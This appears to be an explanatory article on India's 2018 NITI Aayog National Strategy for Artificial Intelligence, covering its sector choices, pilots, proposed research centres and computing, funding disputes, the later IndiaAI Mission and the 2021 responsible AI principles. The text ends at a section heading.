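# India's 2018 National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence and the Modi Government's "AI for All"

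## What the 2018 strategy was and how it chose five sectors

NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* is a discussion paper on how India should use artificial intelligence (AI) and what the state should do to help. The paper, which carried the slogan #AIforAll, came out on 4 June 2018, according to a summary of the same title by the digital-rights group SFLC.in. NITI Aayog picked five sectors for state support (health, agriculture, education, cities and transport) and proposed research centres, shared computing and a marketplace for data. Papers on responsible AI followed in 2021, and Indian officials still cite the 2018 text.

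NITI Aayog, the National Institution for Transforming India, is the government's policy think tank and does not make law. The Union Cabinet created it by resolution on 1 January 2015, and the prime minister, Narendra Modi, chairs it. According to its *Annual Report 2018-19* (2019), it advises the central government and the states, and brings the states' chief ministers together in a Governing Council.

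NITI Aayog's mandate on AI came from one sentence in the budget speech of 1 February 2018. The finance minister, Arun Jaitley, announced that it would "initiate a national program to direct our efforts" in AI, including research and the development of applications. He attached no money to it. In the next paragraph of the speech, he gave the Department of Science and Technology a mission covering robotics, AI and related fields, with its own centres of excellence, so NITI Aayog shared responsibility for AI from the start. The news site FactorDaily reported early on that NITI Aayog had started trial projects in agriculture, health care and regional languages. The strategy paper later made agriculture and health care priority sectors, but not language.

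Despite its title, the paper stops short of being a strategy. Amitabh Kant, then NITI Aayog's chief executive, wrote in the introduction that it was meant to lay the groundwork for one, and called it an "essential pre-read". NITI Aayog describes its recommendations as "descriptive rather than prescriptive", and it deliberately left out funding targets and details of execution because it said these needed wider consultation. Anna Roy, the official who led the work, gave FactorDaily the same reason in an interview that month. FactorDaily put early investment at up to $250 million, without naming the source of the estimate. Roy also mentioned a harder constraint, which was that health and education belong to the states and the central government could implement nothing without their support. SFLC.in recorded that Kant promised a task force to speed things up, but the paper set no funding target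 against which to measure later spending.

In the acknowledgements, Roy credits four NITI Aayog staff with the main work of writing and thanks a long list of outsiders: the Wadhwani Institute for AI, a Mumbai research institute; Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab; Manish Gupta of the company Videoken; Nvidia, Intel and IBM; the IT industry body NASSCOM; and the consultancies McKinsey and Accenture. Roy thanks Accenture a second time for its "special contribution" to producing the report. Several of these firms sell AI or advice about it, and some of the paper's evidence comes from them. The growth estimate is Accenture's, the ranking of sectors is McKinsey's, and IBM was a partner in one of the pilots. Their commercial interest is a reason to ask how each number was produced, though it doesn't prove any of them wrong. The list includes no state governments and no organisations of farmers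 or teachers.

### The case for #AIforAll

NITI Aayog defines #AIforAll as "technology leadership in AI for achieving the greater good". Its case starts with economic growth. It treats AI as a new factor of production alongside labour and capital, and expects it to raise output by automating complex physical tasks, making people and equipment more productive, and spreading innovations from one industry to the industries it trades with. It cites an Accenture estimate that AI would add 1.3 percentage points to India's annual growth rate by 2035. If that increase lasted ten years, it would leave the economy roughly an eighth larger than it would be without it. NITI Aayog gives the estimate one sentence and does not discuss its assumptions, so the figure is more useful as a reason to take AI seriously than as a forecast.

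The slogan "AI for All" also implies a goal beyond growth. Kant wrote that India should aim at "optimisation of social goods, rather than maximisation of topline growth", and NITI Aayog's examples are people whom markets serve badly: villagers far from a clinic, households without formal financial products, and farmers with nobody to ask about a pest. AI is attractive in these cases because it might substitute for scarce expertise at low cost.

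NITI Aayog also wants India to be an "AI Garage" where companies build tools for Indian problems and then take them to other emerging and developing economies, except China. "Solve for India means solve for 40% or more of the world," it writes, without specifying what the 40% is a share of, though presumably it means population. Its example is a system for early diagnosis of tuberculosis, which developers would refine in India and then roll out in South East Asia or Africa. It expects Indian IT companies to sell such tools as a service. The idea depends on how well a tool built for India works in other countries. Tuberculosis is much the same disease everywhere, but farming conditions vary, and NITI Aayog concedes that agricultural tools would need adjusting to each country's climate. An advisory system built on one region's weather records is of little use elsewhere until somebody gathers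 the records there.

Kant also saw an advantage in arriving late. India was some distance from consistently producing pioneering AI, so it could adapt what others had invented while building up its own research. But a few pages later, NITI Aayog warns that countries which wait a few more years to write a strategy are unlikely to catch up. Both claims can be true if latecomers can get the technology cheaply, through published methods and open software, but still have to build up the people and data to adapt it. NITI Aayog never distinguishes the technology from the people and data, though the value of being late depends on which is in short supply.

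### The rule for choosing sectors

NITI Aayog began with eight sectors in which AI might add value: health care, agriculture, transport, retail, manufacturing, energy, smart cities and education. It then considered what leads an industry to adopt AI. Data, regulation and privacy all played a part, but the direct effect on revenue and profit had the most influence. A McKinsey survey also found that the industries furthest ahead in AI planned to increase their investment in it the most, so without intervention their lead would grow.

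NITI Aayog next looked for sectors where much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. Companies cannot charge for these benefits, which economists call externalities, so they invest less than society would want. NITI Aayog concluded that where externalities far outweigh a company's own return, the government's role becomes "pivotal". In effect, the state should lead when a project would cost more than any company could earn from it but less than it is worth to society.

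Agriculture is the clearest case. It employs 49% of India's workforce and produces 16% of its GDP. Yet McKinsey ranked AI's potential value in agriculture in the bottom third of the 19 sectors it compared, and the adoption survey did not include farming. NITI Aayog sees the low ranking as a possible reason companies had stayed away. A firm that helps smallholders grow a little more earns very little from it because they have little to spend, while the gains go to household income, food supply and groundwater conservation. The work also needs many parties to cooperate, and a single company has no good reason to organise them.

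NITI Aayog left banking and manufacturing to the market because companies there were already adopting AI. Banks were using it for chatbots, fraud detection and credit scoring. In manufacturing, a study by the consultancy BCG ranked India third in the world for AI implementation, ahead of Germany, with 19% of companies using it to a significant extent. Roy told FactorDaily that in sectors full of public goods, "we cannot depend on private motive to deploy AI".

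The rule is standard economics, but NITI Aayog applied it by judgement and did not estimate the size of the spillovers in any sector. McKinsey's ranking suggests that the commercial opportunity in farming is small, but the argument also needed evidence that the social benefit is large. Private money was also less scarce than the rule implies. NITI Aayog reports that about 50 Indian farm-technology start-ups raised $313 million in 2016, calls health one of the hottest areas for AI start-ups, and notes that most of the large AI investments of the previous two years had gone into self-driving vehicles. It also dropped energy from the long list without giving a reason, although cleaner and steadier electricity benefits many people who did not buy the software.

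The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, objected in its June 2018 critique, *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, that the list omitted manufacturing, services and defence. The objection is weak for manufacturing, because the omission follows directly from the rule. It is stronger for services, because letting banks pay for their own AI leaves open who protects their customers, and NITI Aayog expects uses such as credit scores based on social media data. The group's best point was that NITI Aayog dropped accessibility for disabled people, which an earlier government task force had made one of its ten domains. Few markets fit the rule better, since the customers are few and poor but each would benefit greatly.

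### Five sectors and the evidence for them

In **health care**, the problem was that specialists were too few and too far from patients. By NITI Aayog's figures, India had 0.76 doctors and 1.3 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with the 1 and 3.5 recommended by the World Health Organization. The Tata Memorial Hospital in Mumbai registered more than 67,000 new cancer patients in 2015, and over a fifth of them travelled an average of more than 1,800 kilometres from four northern and eastern states. The country had barely 2,000 pathologists with experience in oncology for over a million new cancer cases a year. NITI Aayog proposed software to help general pathologists make good diagnoses, and planned a national library of expertly labelled slides to train it. The numbers it offered in support are mostly forecasts of market size, and none are results from Indian patients.

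In **agriculture**, fruit and vegetable growers might receive as little as 20% of the final price. NITI Aayog wanted AI to monitor soil and crops, warn of pests, advise on sowing and predict prices. Its main example was a sowing app from Microsoft and ICRISAT, an international crop research institute. Farmers needed only a phone that could receive text messages, not sensors. In 2017 the programme reached more than 3,000 farmers in Andhra Pradesh and Karnataka, and yields rose by 10% to 30% across crops.

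NITI Aayog describes no comparison group for the rise in yields, and it does not explain how the organisers chose the farmers or whether the baseline was a neighbour's field or the previous year's harvest. In rain-fed farming, a good monsoon alone can raise yields a lot. According to FactorDaily, Microsoft began with 175 farmers in June 2016, used 30 years of local climate data to work out when the soil would hold enough moisture, and reported a 30% gain in its own case study. But the messages also covered fertiliser, manure, seed treatment and sowing depth, so even if the whole gain was real, some of it may have come from ordinary agronomic advice that any extension worker could have given.

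Most children enrolled in Indian **schools**, but many left or learned little. Retention was 70.7% at elementary level, and in rural areas only 47.8% of Class 5 pupils could read a Class 2 text. Because teachers often face several grades in one room, NITI Aayog proposed software that adapts lessons to each child. It also proposed using automated systems to post teachers to schools that lack them, and predicting which pupils will drop out. Andhra Pradesh had tried such predictions with Microsoft, and the state's model identified about 19,500 probable dropouts from government schools in the Visakhapatnam district for the 2018–19 school year.

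NITI Aayog lists the kinds of data used in the model, including gender, family circumstances, marks, school buildings and teachers' skills. It gives no accuracy figure, and could hardly have had one for that school year, since the children had yet to stay or leave. Judging the model would require knowing how many of the 19,500 pupils it flagged then left, and how many it had not flagged also left. NITI Aayog fairly calls the work a "preliminary experiment". Microsoft told FactorDaily that it had used 100 parameters on 100,000 pupils and was already expanding to 600,000.

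The **smart cities** proposals built on the existing Smart Cities Mission, which covered 99 cities with expected investment of INR 204,000 crore (a crore is ten million, so about two trillion rupees). NITI Aayog suggested AI for street lighting, citizens' complaints, crowd control and cyber-defence, and for command centres that would monitor people's movements and scan social media for activity that might "disrupt public peace". Surveillance was the most intrusive of the proposals, and the evidence for it is the weakest in the five chapters. In a single sentence, NITI Aayog reports that the crime rate in Surat, a city in Gujarat with a network of more than 600 cameras, fell by 27% after AI-powered safety systems were introduced. It gives no source or dates for the figure, does not specify which crimes are included, and does not compare the fall with similar cities or with the trend before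 the cameras, so the figure cannot show that the systems reduced crime.

For **transport**, NITI Aayog cited 146,133 road deaths in 2015. Its proposals included adaptive traffic signals, accident maps, parking guidance and sensors to monitor railway equipment. It judged self-driving cars uneconomic in India because drivers cost so little, and recommended driver-assistance systems instead. It concluded that the technology was mature enough for Indian conditions because, by the Stanford AI Index's count, software that had misclassified 28.5% of objects in 2010 now got only 2.5% wrong. A score on a test of labelled photographs is weak evidence for that, especially since NITI Aayog describes Indian traffic as chaotic in the same passage.

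### What became of two pilots

NITI Aayog signed a statement of intent with IBM on 4 May 2018, a month before the paper appeared. According to *NITI Aayog, IBM to employ AI in agriculture*, a page on the government business site IndBiz, IBM was to develop a model to predict crop yields and try it in ten districts across seven states, from Assam to Rajasthan. These were "aspirational districts", poor areas that NITI Aayog had chosen in January 2018 for rapid improvement. The model would combine satellite data, soil records and weather forecasts to give farmers real-time advice.

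In June NITI Aayog described the project as already "being implemented", which seems to overstate its progress. In a feature for *The Tribune* the same year, Ranjan quoted a senior NITI Aayog adviser on what officials could do "once the model is developed", and reported that Google had also joined the effort. If NITI Aayog or IBM ever published yields, forecast errors or the number of farmers reached, those figures are hard to find, and whether the model worked remains unknown.

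The eye-screening pilot was meant to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. Doctors can often prevent this if they catch the disease early. Health workers were to photograph patients' eyes with the 3Nethra, a portable camera from the Indian company Forus Health, and Microsoft's software would check the images for disease, even at village camps with poor connectivity. In October 2018 BioSpectrum India (2018) reported a broader agreement under which Microsoft planned to help NITI Aayog write a blueprint for screening programmes that central and state governments could adopt. Nine months later, in a written reply to a parliamentary question about AI in public health, the health minister, Harsh Vardhan, said that NITI Aayog "is working on" retinopathy screening. The reply, the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Artificial Intelligence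 in Public Health System* (2019), used wording close to that of the 2018 paper and gave no results. The funding framework for the wider strategy was also still in preparation.

The Microsoft version is hard to trace after that. NITI Aayog's *Low-Cost, AI-Based Ophthalmic Diagnostics for Millions* (2025), a profile of the 3Nethra, doesn't mention the pilot (and gives the number of people screened as 3 million in one place and 20 million in another). But NITI Aayog did fund a proper test of the idea, which Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues reported in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025). They used a Forus camera with software from other companies, and in 2021 they ran three programs on images from 250 people with diabetes in and around Chandigarh. One program found disease in 89% of eyes, while the expert grader had found it in about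 27%. The best program correctly cleared 96% of healthy eyes but caught only 68% of diseased ones.

Its maker spent four months improving it, and in 2022 the team installed it at a community health centre in the Moga district of Punjab, where it screened 343 patients. It caught 79% of the eyes with disease serious enough to refer. For retinopathy of any degree, Duggal and colleagues report that it caught 99.6% of cases and correctly cleared 64.7% of healthy eyes. But by their own counts, the software found disease in 124 eyes and the human graders in 189, so it could not have caught 99.6% of cases. The counts fit very closely if the two percentages were swapped. In that case, the software still missed about a third of diseased eyes, much as it had in Chandigarh.

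Follow-up was a problem as well as accuracy. Of 64 patients whom the centre referred to an eye doctor, the researchers reached 28 by phone, and only nine reported following the advice. Some of the others may have gone too, but several of those who did go ended up at facilities with no eye care. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. The 2018 strategy had argued that AI could make up for a shortage of specialists. In Moga it did some of their screening, but patients still had to reach a specialist for treatment.

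Officials now describe such screening as part of normal service. The Press Information Bureau, the government's publicity arm, wrote in February 2026 that AI tools enable frontline workers to check for diabetic retinopathy. But the community screening programme that the government had launched two months earlier was still a pilot, run by the armed forces' medical services at seven sites from Pune to Jorhat. IANS's *India launches AI-driven community screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that district health administrations will coordinate the programme's referrals. The Moga trial lost track of most of its patients at the referral stage.

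## The institutions the strategy proposed and what was built

Pilots such as the eye screening in Moga used software that companies had already written. In 2018, NITI Aayog proposed developing such tools in India through university centres for basic research, industry-led centres to turn that research into products, a shared computer for both, and a marketplace for data and finished models. Indian researchers published 3,301 AI papers in 2016, up from 331 ten years earlier, but they mostly worked in separate institutes and had nowhere to test an idea at full scale.

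### Research centres and their cost

Centres of Research Excellence, or COREs, would do the basic research at existing institutions such as the Indian Institute of Science and the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs). An institute would apply for the status by showing that it had the staff, and could then work on anything from computer vision to learning from small sets of data. Each CORE might cost INR 50–100 crore. Because qualified staff were scarce, NITI Aayog suggested internationally competitive pay to bring Indian academics home and fellowships to keep doctoral students from leaving.

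COREs would feed their results to International Centres for Transformational AI (ICTAIs), which would build and sell applications. A new body, ICTAI Inc., would choose and fund these centres. The government would provide its initial funding, but most of its managers would come from the private sector. Each centre would have one corporate partner, chosen by competition, which could own a share of it. In return, the partner would get good training data, computing power and the right to count its spending towards its social-responsibility obligations. The model was DARPA, the American defence research agency, which gives small teams a fixed time to solve a hard problem. ICTAIs, too, would be free to shut down failing projects.

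NITI Aayog put the starting cost of an ICTAI at INR 200–500 crore over five years, shared between the state and industry. One centre for each of the five priority sectors would therefore have cost INR 1,000–2,500 crore. The paper did not specify the public share. The funding plan was also in tension with the rule for choosing sectors, because it relied on companies to invest where they had too little to gain. It was far from certain that data and publicity would persuade them.

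### AIRAWAT and the petaflop

Both kinds of centre would use AIRAWAT, a cloud computing platform for AI. A box in the strategy, credited to the chipmaker Nvidia, proposed a capacity of 100 "AI petaflops", like that of Japan's ABCI supercomputer, but did not estimate how much computing Indian researchers would need. Nvidia had a commercial interest in the platform's size, since most supercomputers with specialised processors used its chips.

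A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. An "AI" petaflop counts calculations on short, imprecise numbers, which are adequate for training a model and which chips can process much faster than the long ones that scientific simulations require. The TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, uses long, 64-bit numbers. On that test ABCI reached only 19.9 petaflops, according to a table by Singh and Mahindru in *AIRAWAT*, NITI Aayog's January 2020 paper developing the idea. India's fastest machine reached 3.8.

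Singh and Mahindru recommended one large, government-funded public computing facility. They argued that several small machines would duplicate the costs of buildings and support staff, and could not handle big projects. Renting from commercial clouds raised worries about privacy and unpredictable bills. The existing supercomputers were already full and had been designed for other work.

### The marketplace and its obstacles

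Data was the other shortage. A few large companies held most of the usable data, and start-ups could rarely afford to collect, label and model their own. NITI Aayog therefore proposed a National AI Marketplace with three modules. In the data module, a diagnostic centre could, for example, sell scans to a company that predicts disease, with its patients' permission. In the annotation module, people would label raw data such as photographs and recordings. The model module would sell trained models, most likely as a pay-per-use service, and public bodies could post problems there for developers to solve.

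Data is hard to sell because a copy is as useful as the original. A buyer could resell it without paying the person who collected it. A central exchange that held everyone's data could enforce rules against this, but NITI Aayog expected most owners to refuse to store their data on somebody else's computers, since it could be copied so easily. It preferred a decentralised exchange built on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many parties hold in matching copies so that none of them can secretly change it. Owners could keep their data, and the shared record would show who had bought what.

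This addressed distrust of the exchange better than it addressed copying, because the record covers only sales made through the marketplace and would not show a buyer privately passing on a file. NITI Aayog also admitted that companies might not want to share data at all and that prices would be hard to set, because the value of a dataset depends on what data the buyer already has. For example, health and school records for the same people are worth more together than apart. It was also unclear who should build the marketplace. The paper said that the government was not equipped to do so and should write rules for private operators, but suggested a few lines later that the government might make a first attempt.

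### A "CERN for AI" and jobs in labelling

The most ambitious proposal was an international laboratory called the "CERN for AI", an idea NITI Aayog took from the psychologist Gary Marcus. Governments and large technology companies would pay for it, NITI Aayog would coordinate the start, and researchers in different countries would study shared problems such as how to explain a model's decisions. But CERN brings physicists together largely because its accelerators are too expensive for one country, and a laboratory spread across countries would have no such machine to bring researchers together. The proposal had no budget or list of willing partners. NITI Aayog's funding request the following year did not include the laboratory, and reports describe the request as covering the research centres and AIRAWAT.

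For workers, NITI Aayog proposed tax breaks for retraining, certificates that employers could trust, and one-year AI courses for graduates of other subjects. It also wanted tax holidays for companies that hired people to label data. Labelling work, such as tagging pictures and transcribing speech, takes little training, and NITI Aayog hoped that Indians could do it for customers worldwide, replacing some of the outsourcing jobs that automation threatened. Its example was Samasource, a company that had hired nearly 8,000 people in Kenya, Uganda, Haiti and India over ten years. That is a useful number of jobs for poor districts, but far too few to show that labelling could employ as many people as India's outsourcing industry. The plan also depended on a forecast that machines would not take over the labelling soon.

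### The dispute over money and control

Swarajya's *NITI Aayog unveils Rs 7500 crore mega plan* reports that in 2019 NITI Aayog asked the Cabinet for INR 7,500 crore over three years to build five COREs, 20 ICTAIs and AIRAWAT. At the strategy's prices, the 25 centres alone would have cost between INR 4,250 crore and INR 10,500 crore, so the request was roughly in line with the strategy's estimates, although NITI Aayog now assumed four ICTAIs per sector.

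The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) had announced its own plan, a national AI centre, in January 2019. Entrackr put the ministry's funding proposal at INR 400 crore, while Analytics Insight reports that MeitY said it would need INR 470–480 crore to run the programme. NITI Aayog wanted more than 15 times either amount. MeitY objected to a think tank running the work, while a NITI Aayog official told reporters that no single ministry should have a monopoly on AI, according to Electronics B2B.

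A finance ministry committee then cleared INR 7,000 crore for NITI Aayog, as Electronics For You's *Finance Ministry Finally Clears NITI Aayog's Rs 7,000 Cr AI Plan* reported. The money still needed the Cabinet's approval. Meanwhile, the government set up a panel under its principal scientific adviser, K. VijayRaghavan, to decide which agency should do what. Its members included the heads of both rival bodies, according to Global Government Forum's *Indian government intervenes in battle over AI roles*.

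In December 2019, members of parliament asked how far the strategy and its centres had progressed. The minister replied that the details of implementation "are being finalised" (Ministry of Planning, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). The dispute reportedly ended in 2020, when MeitY was given the national programme to carry out and NITI Aayog was left to help with planning, according to industry sources in *MeitY gets go ahead to implement national AI mission*. NITI Aayog had won the argument about money but no longer controlled the programme, and its INR 7,000 crore plan did not go ahead in the form it had proposed.

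### What became of the centres and AIRAWAT

NITI Aayog began announcing ICTAIs before it had the money for them. In September 2018 it agreed with Intel and the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research to set up a "Model ICTAI" in Bengaluru for health care, agriculture and transport. Anand (2018), in *NITI Aayog partner with Intel, TIFR to set up model AI Centre*, explicitly presents it as a product of the strategy. Two months later, according to BioSpectrum India's *Maharashtra Govt. launches AI Centre for rural healthcare* (2018), the state of Maharashtra signed an agreement with the Wadhwani institute for another centre, on rural health. Intel and Wadhwani had both contributed to the strategy paper. When parliament asked about the centres a year later, the minister mentioned neither of these, and the announcements are poor evidence that either one opened.

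The same reply is better evidence of the strategy's influence, because in it the Ministry of Planning stated that the AI part of the Department of Science and Technology's mission on cyber-physical systems would follow NITI Aayog's recommendations. But the mission had also influenced the strategy, since NITI Aayog had arrived at its COREs and ICTAIs by merging four kinds of centre from the mission's project report.

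The later Centres of Excellence closely resemble the ICTAIs. In the budget speech of February 2023, the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, announced three of them, for health, agriculture and sustainable cities, in which companies would work with leading universities. The education ministry later gave the three INR 990 crore over five years, or INR 330 crore each. In 2025 Sitharaman added a fourth, for education, with INR 500 crore. The four centres cover four of the strategy's five sectors, and the funding for each is within the range NITI Aayog had suggested for an ICTAI. However, neither speech credited the strategy, and universities lead these centres, whereas companies were to lead the ICTAIs. By August 2026 the central government had also approved 58 centres for state governments and started work on 22, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute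 Projects* (2026).

AIRAWAT is the clearest case of a proposal in the 2018 paper that the government built. IndBiz's *NITI Aayog plans cloud platform for next-gen tech* (2020) traces the plan directly to the strategy, and a machine of that name now runs at C-DAC, the government's computing research centre, under MeitY. C-DAC rated it at 200 AI petaflops, twice the original proposal. Joined to an older C-DAC machine, it came 75th in the TOP500 list of June 2023 with 8.5 petaflops, a much lower figure because the list uses a different measure.

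### The IndiaAI Mission

The IndiaAI Mission, a MeitY programme to subsidise computing, data, models, start-ups and training, brought much larger sums. In March 2024 the Cabinet approved INR 10,371.92 crore for it over five years. That is at least four times what the strategy implied the five ICTAIs would cost, and about 50% more than the sum NITI Aayog had cleared with the finance ministry.

Spending has been much slower. The mission spent INR 19.24 crore in 2024–25, according to the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). For the next year the government budgeted INR 2,000 crore, which CeRAI's *Announcements on AI in the 2025-26 Union Budget* noted was more than eleven times the previous year's revised estimate. The government later cut this to INR 800 crore, and it set aside INR 1,000 crore for 2026–27. By 9 February 2026 the agency running the mission had received a total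 of INR 400.94 crore, according to a parliamentary answer relayed by the blog veda.ng. That is 3.9% of the approved total, and almost exactly what MeitY had asked for in 2019. Business Standard (2026) reported that MeitY named low spending on the mission as one of the reasons for a cut to the ministry's budget.

The way the mission provides computing partly explains this. AIRAWAT was to be a single public machine, but the mission signs up private companies that buy graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations, and rent them out at prices set by competitive bidding. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* lists 14 providers with data centres from Jamnagar to Bengaluru. The government reportedly pays about 40% of the bill and the user pays the rest, so the government spends little when few people use the chips. This is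 close to the scattered, commercial arrangement that Singh and Mahindru advised against, though it serves the same start-ups and researchers.

The official count of GPUs was 38,231 in March 2026, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). This count can include GPUs that have not yet been installed. In June 2025, the government had approved 34,333 GPUs but companies had installed only about 17,300, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. veda.ng cites press reports of a letter in which the agency counted 33,099 committed GPUs, of which it had assigned 12,638 and users were running only 7,418.

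ANI reported that by August 2026 the government had granted 9.3 million GPU hours to 237 projects. All 38,231 chips running continuously would supply that in about ten days. The figure probably leaves out the biggest users, because Sarvam AI, a company building Indian language models, reportedly received 4,096 GPUs for six months, or nearly 18 million hours.

The price of this computing also depends on the chip. The Press Information Bureau advertises INR 65 an hour, but the winning bid for an Nvidia H100, a chip suited to training large models, was INR 153. After the subsidy, a user pays about INR 92, according to Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*. That is still cheap compared with commercial clouds.

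In a February 2026 speech published on narendramodi.in, Modi promised 24,000 more GPUs within six months. The deadline passed in August. In October officials were describing a new round for 10,000, and one conceded that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" (Business Standard, *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). The government now plans to let providers sell spare capacity abroad. It also plans to buy five years of computing time on the new chips in advance, which would move the risk of idle machines from the companies to the state. At INR 115 per GPU-hour, the average winning bid in earlier rounds, using 10,000 GPUs constantly for five years would cost about INR 5,000 crore, nearly half the mission's budget.

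MeitY has also ordered its own machine, which is closer to the original idea of AIRAWAT. ANI reports a speed of about 1.1 exaflops (1,100 petaflops) and a site at a government data centre in Delhi.

AIKosh, the mission's data platform, opened in a trial version in March 2025. According to the Press Information Bureau, its 11,000 registered users had made 26,000 downloads by December 2025, and it held 7,541 datasets and 273 models by February 2026. It partly overlaps with the National AI Marketplace, but officials describe it as a shared library and do not mention a blockchain or paying people to contribute. It is closer to another, simpler recommendation in the 2018 paper, that the government should publish its own data in machine-readable form.

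The budget for AIKosh is INR 199.55 crore, under 2% of the mission's total. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, objects that computing takes over 40%, even though chips will get cheaper without India's help and nobody else will collect data in India's languages. The low use of the GPUs supports this objection, but start-ups that need to train a model this year cannot wait five years for cheaper chips. The mission is backing 20 proposals for Indian models, several of them for Indian languages, which NITI Aayog had suggested in 2018 as a worthy "moonshot".

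The mission has INR 882.94 crore for skills and plans to support more than 8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 postgraduates and 500 doctoral students. The doctoral places resemble the fellowships NITI Aayog wanted. The mission has picked 543 sites for teaching laboratories in data and AI. It had opened 27 by February 2026, veda.ng reports, and had opened no more when the government answered parliament in July, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

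## The responsible AI principles and how they were to be enforced

NITI Aayog expected its research centres to set ethical standards for AI as well as advance the technology. Each centre would have an ethics council, and the councils would together define standard practice along the lines of the charter of OpenAI, the American AI company. The government never built the centres in that form, so the councils had no institutions to host them. NITI Aayog returned to the other subjects of the 2018 ethics chapter in 2020 and turned them into seven principles in 2021.

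### The 2018 ethics chapter and its critics

NITI Aayog warned that a system that learns from old decisions can also learn the prejudices in them, although many developers assumed that algorithms were neutral. It proposed identifying and reducing bias case by case until researchers found a better approach. On transparency, it wanted systems that could explain their decisions. It saw little point in publishing code, which few customers could read, and worried that people who knew a system's parameters would game it. On privacy, it relied mainly on a data protection law that a committee under Justice B. N. Srikrishna was then drafting. It also recommended research on methods such as differential privacy, which lets researchers learn about a population while revealing almost nothing about any one person in it.

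The most specific proposal was a four-part scheme for liability. Suppose a hospital uses diagnostic software that misses a tumour. NITI Aayog preferred a negligence test to strict liability, so the patient would have to prove that someone had been careless. A "safe harbour" would limit the developer's liability if it had taken appropriate steps to design, test, monitor and improve the product. If the developer and the hospital were both at fault, each would pay only its own share. Under joint liability, the patient could collect the full amount from either, which matters if one of them is bankrupt. Finally, nobody could sue over a harm that had not yet happened.

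All four parts favour the defendant. That may encourage start-ups, but negligence is hard to prove when nobody can explain what the software did, a "black box" problem NITI Aayog had described two pages earlier. It wanted the debate to move from who pays to what failed, as in air crash investigations. But an international treaty also makes airlines compensate injured passengers up to a fixed sum without proof of fault.

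The Centre for Internet and Society argued that safe harbours should wait until India had testing and quality standards for critical uses such as health care. That seems right, because without a standard nobody can tell whether a company took "appropriate steps". SFLC.in's *Welcome AI!* doubted that safe harbours would work in cases of gross negligence. This objection is weaker, since a grossly negligent company would not qualify for one.

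The Centre also found no remedy for people harmed by AI, no tools for checking fairness, no protection for whistleblowers and no requirement for human control of dangerous systems. It distrusted self-regulation because India lacked strong industry bodies to run it, and it objected to calling India an "ideal test-bed" when the country had no comprehensive privacy law. SFLC.in wanted the government to be open about its own use of AI and criticised the plans to monitor crowds and social media.

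NITI Aayog responded to several of these points in its *Approach Document for India* (2021), Part 1 of its papers on responsible AI. Part 1 calls for grievance procedures, compensation, impact assessments and audits. It includes a checklist for developers, who are to measure error rates for different groups, and to let people challenge decisions and humans step in where a mistake could do serious harm. Its response on surveillance was weaker, since it treats covert face recognition as a privacy risk but presents the 1,100 cameras that watched crowds at the 2019 Kumbh Mela, a Hindu pilgrimage, simply as an example of AI in use. It does not cover military AI or the "kill switches" that the Centre wanted for machines that move. NITI Aayog also dropped its liability scheme without replacing it, and warned that a lack of consequences could weaken the incentive to act responsibly.

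### From the consultation to seven principles

The consultation began with a workshop in December 2019, according to the World Economic Forum's *Towards Responsible #AIforAll in India*. The Forum organised the workshop and became NITI Aayog's partner in the work. NITI Aayog presented its draft, *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020), to experts on 21 July 2020. It then invited public comments, which it had not done in 2018. In Part 1, NITI Aayog thanks Microsoft for enabling the legal advice and lists Google among the contributors.

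The comments seem to have had some effect. *Comments on the Working Document*, written by Mohandas, Basu and Tandon for the Centre for Internet and Society, praised the draft as the first Indian policy document of its kind to invoke the Constitution and fundamental rights. But it wanted designers to make AI "enable fundamental rights", which asks for more than avoiding harm. NITI Aayog changed the basis of its principles from AI being "used beneficially" in the draft to systems designed "in a manner that enables fundamental rights" in the final text. The paper also objected that the word "users" blurred the difference between a police officer operating face recognition and the people in front of the camera. NITI Aayog replaced the word with "relevant stakeholders" in one of the headings the paper had criticised. It did not adopt the paper's boldest request, a moratorium on AI in policing,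 courts and other areas where the potential harm was high and the effects unknown.

The seven principles are:

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | AI works as intended, developers monitor it throughout its life, and people get redress and compensation for unexpected harm |
| Equality | People in the same relevant circumstances get the same treatment |
| Inclusivity and non-discrimination | Nobody qualified loses an opportunity because of their identity, and everyone can afford to challenge an adverse decision |
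| Privacy and security | Training data stays private and secure, and only authorised people have access |
| Transparency | Developers record how a system works and open it to outside audit "to the extent possible" |
| Accountability | Everyone who designs, develops or deploys a system is responsible for their actions, assesses its impact and sets up audits |
| Protection and reinforcement of positive human values | AI promotes positive human values and does not disturb social harmony "in any way" |

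NITI Aayog arrived at these principles by studying harms that AI had caused around the world and matching them to provisions of the Constitution. Article 14 guarantees equal treatment to people in equal positions, and the second principle applies nearly the same rule to software. Articles 15 and 16 prohibit discrimination, and the third principle repeats NITI Aayog's summary of them, including the list of religion, race, caste, sex, descent, place of birth and residence. Article 21 protects life and liberty. The Supreme Court has held that this includes privacy, and several High Courts have extended it to health care and health insurance, so a wrong decision about someone's benefits can be a constitutional matter. Article 38 directs the state to reduce inequality and secure a living wage, which bears on automation, but none of the seven principles deals with job losses. For transparency and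 accountability, NITI Aayog cites the courts' general approach rather than a particular article.

NITI Aayog lists Article 38 of the Constitution under fundamental rights, but it is a directive principle, which courts cannot enforce. Fundamental rights mainly bind the state, so a private lender or recruiter would usually have to follow them only if an ordinary law required it. Mohandas and colleagues noted, however, that when a company performs a public function for the government, the state remains accountable to citizens for any violation of their rights.

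### Minority rights and "social harmony"

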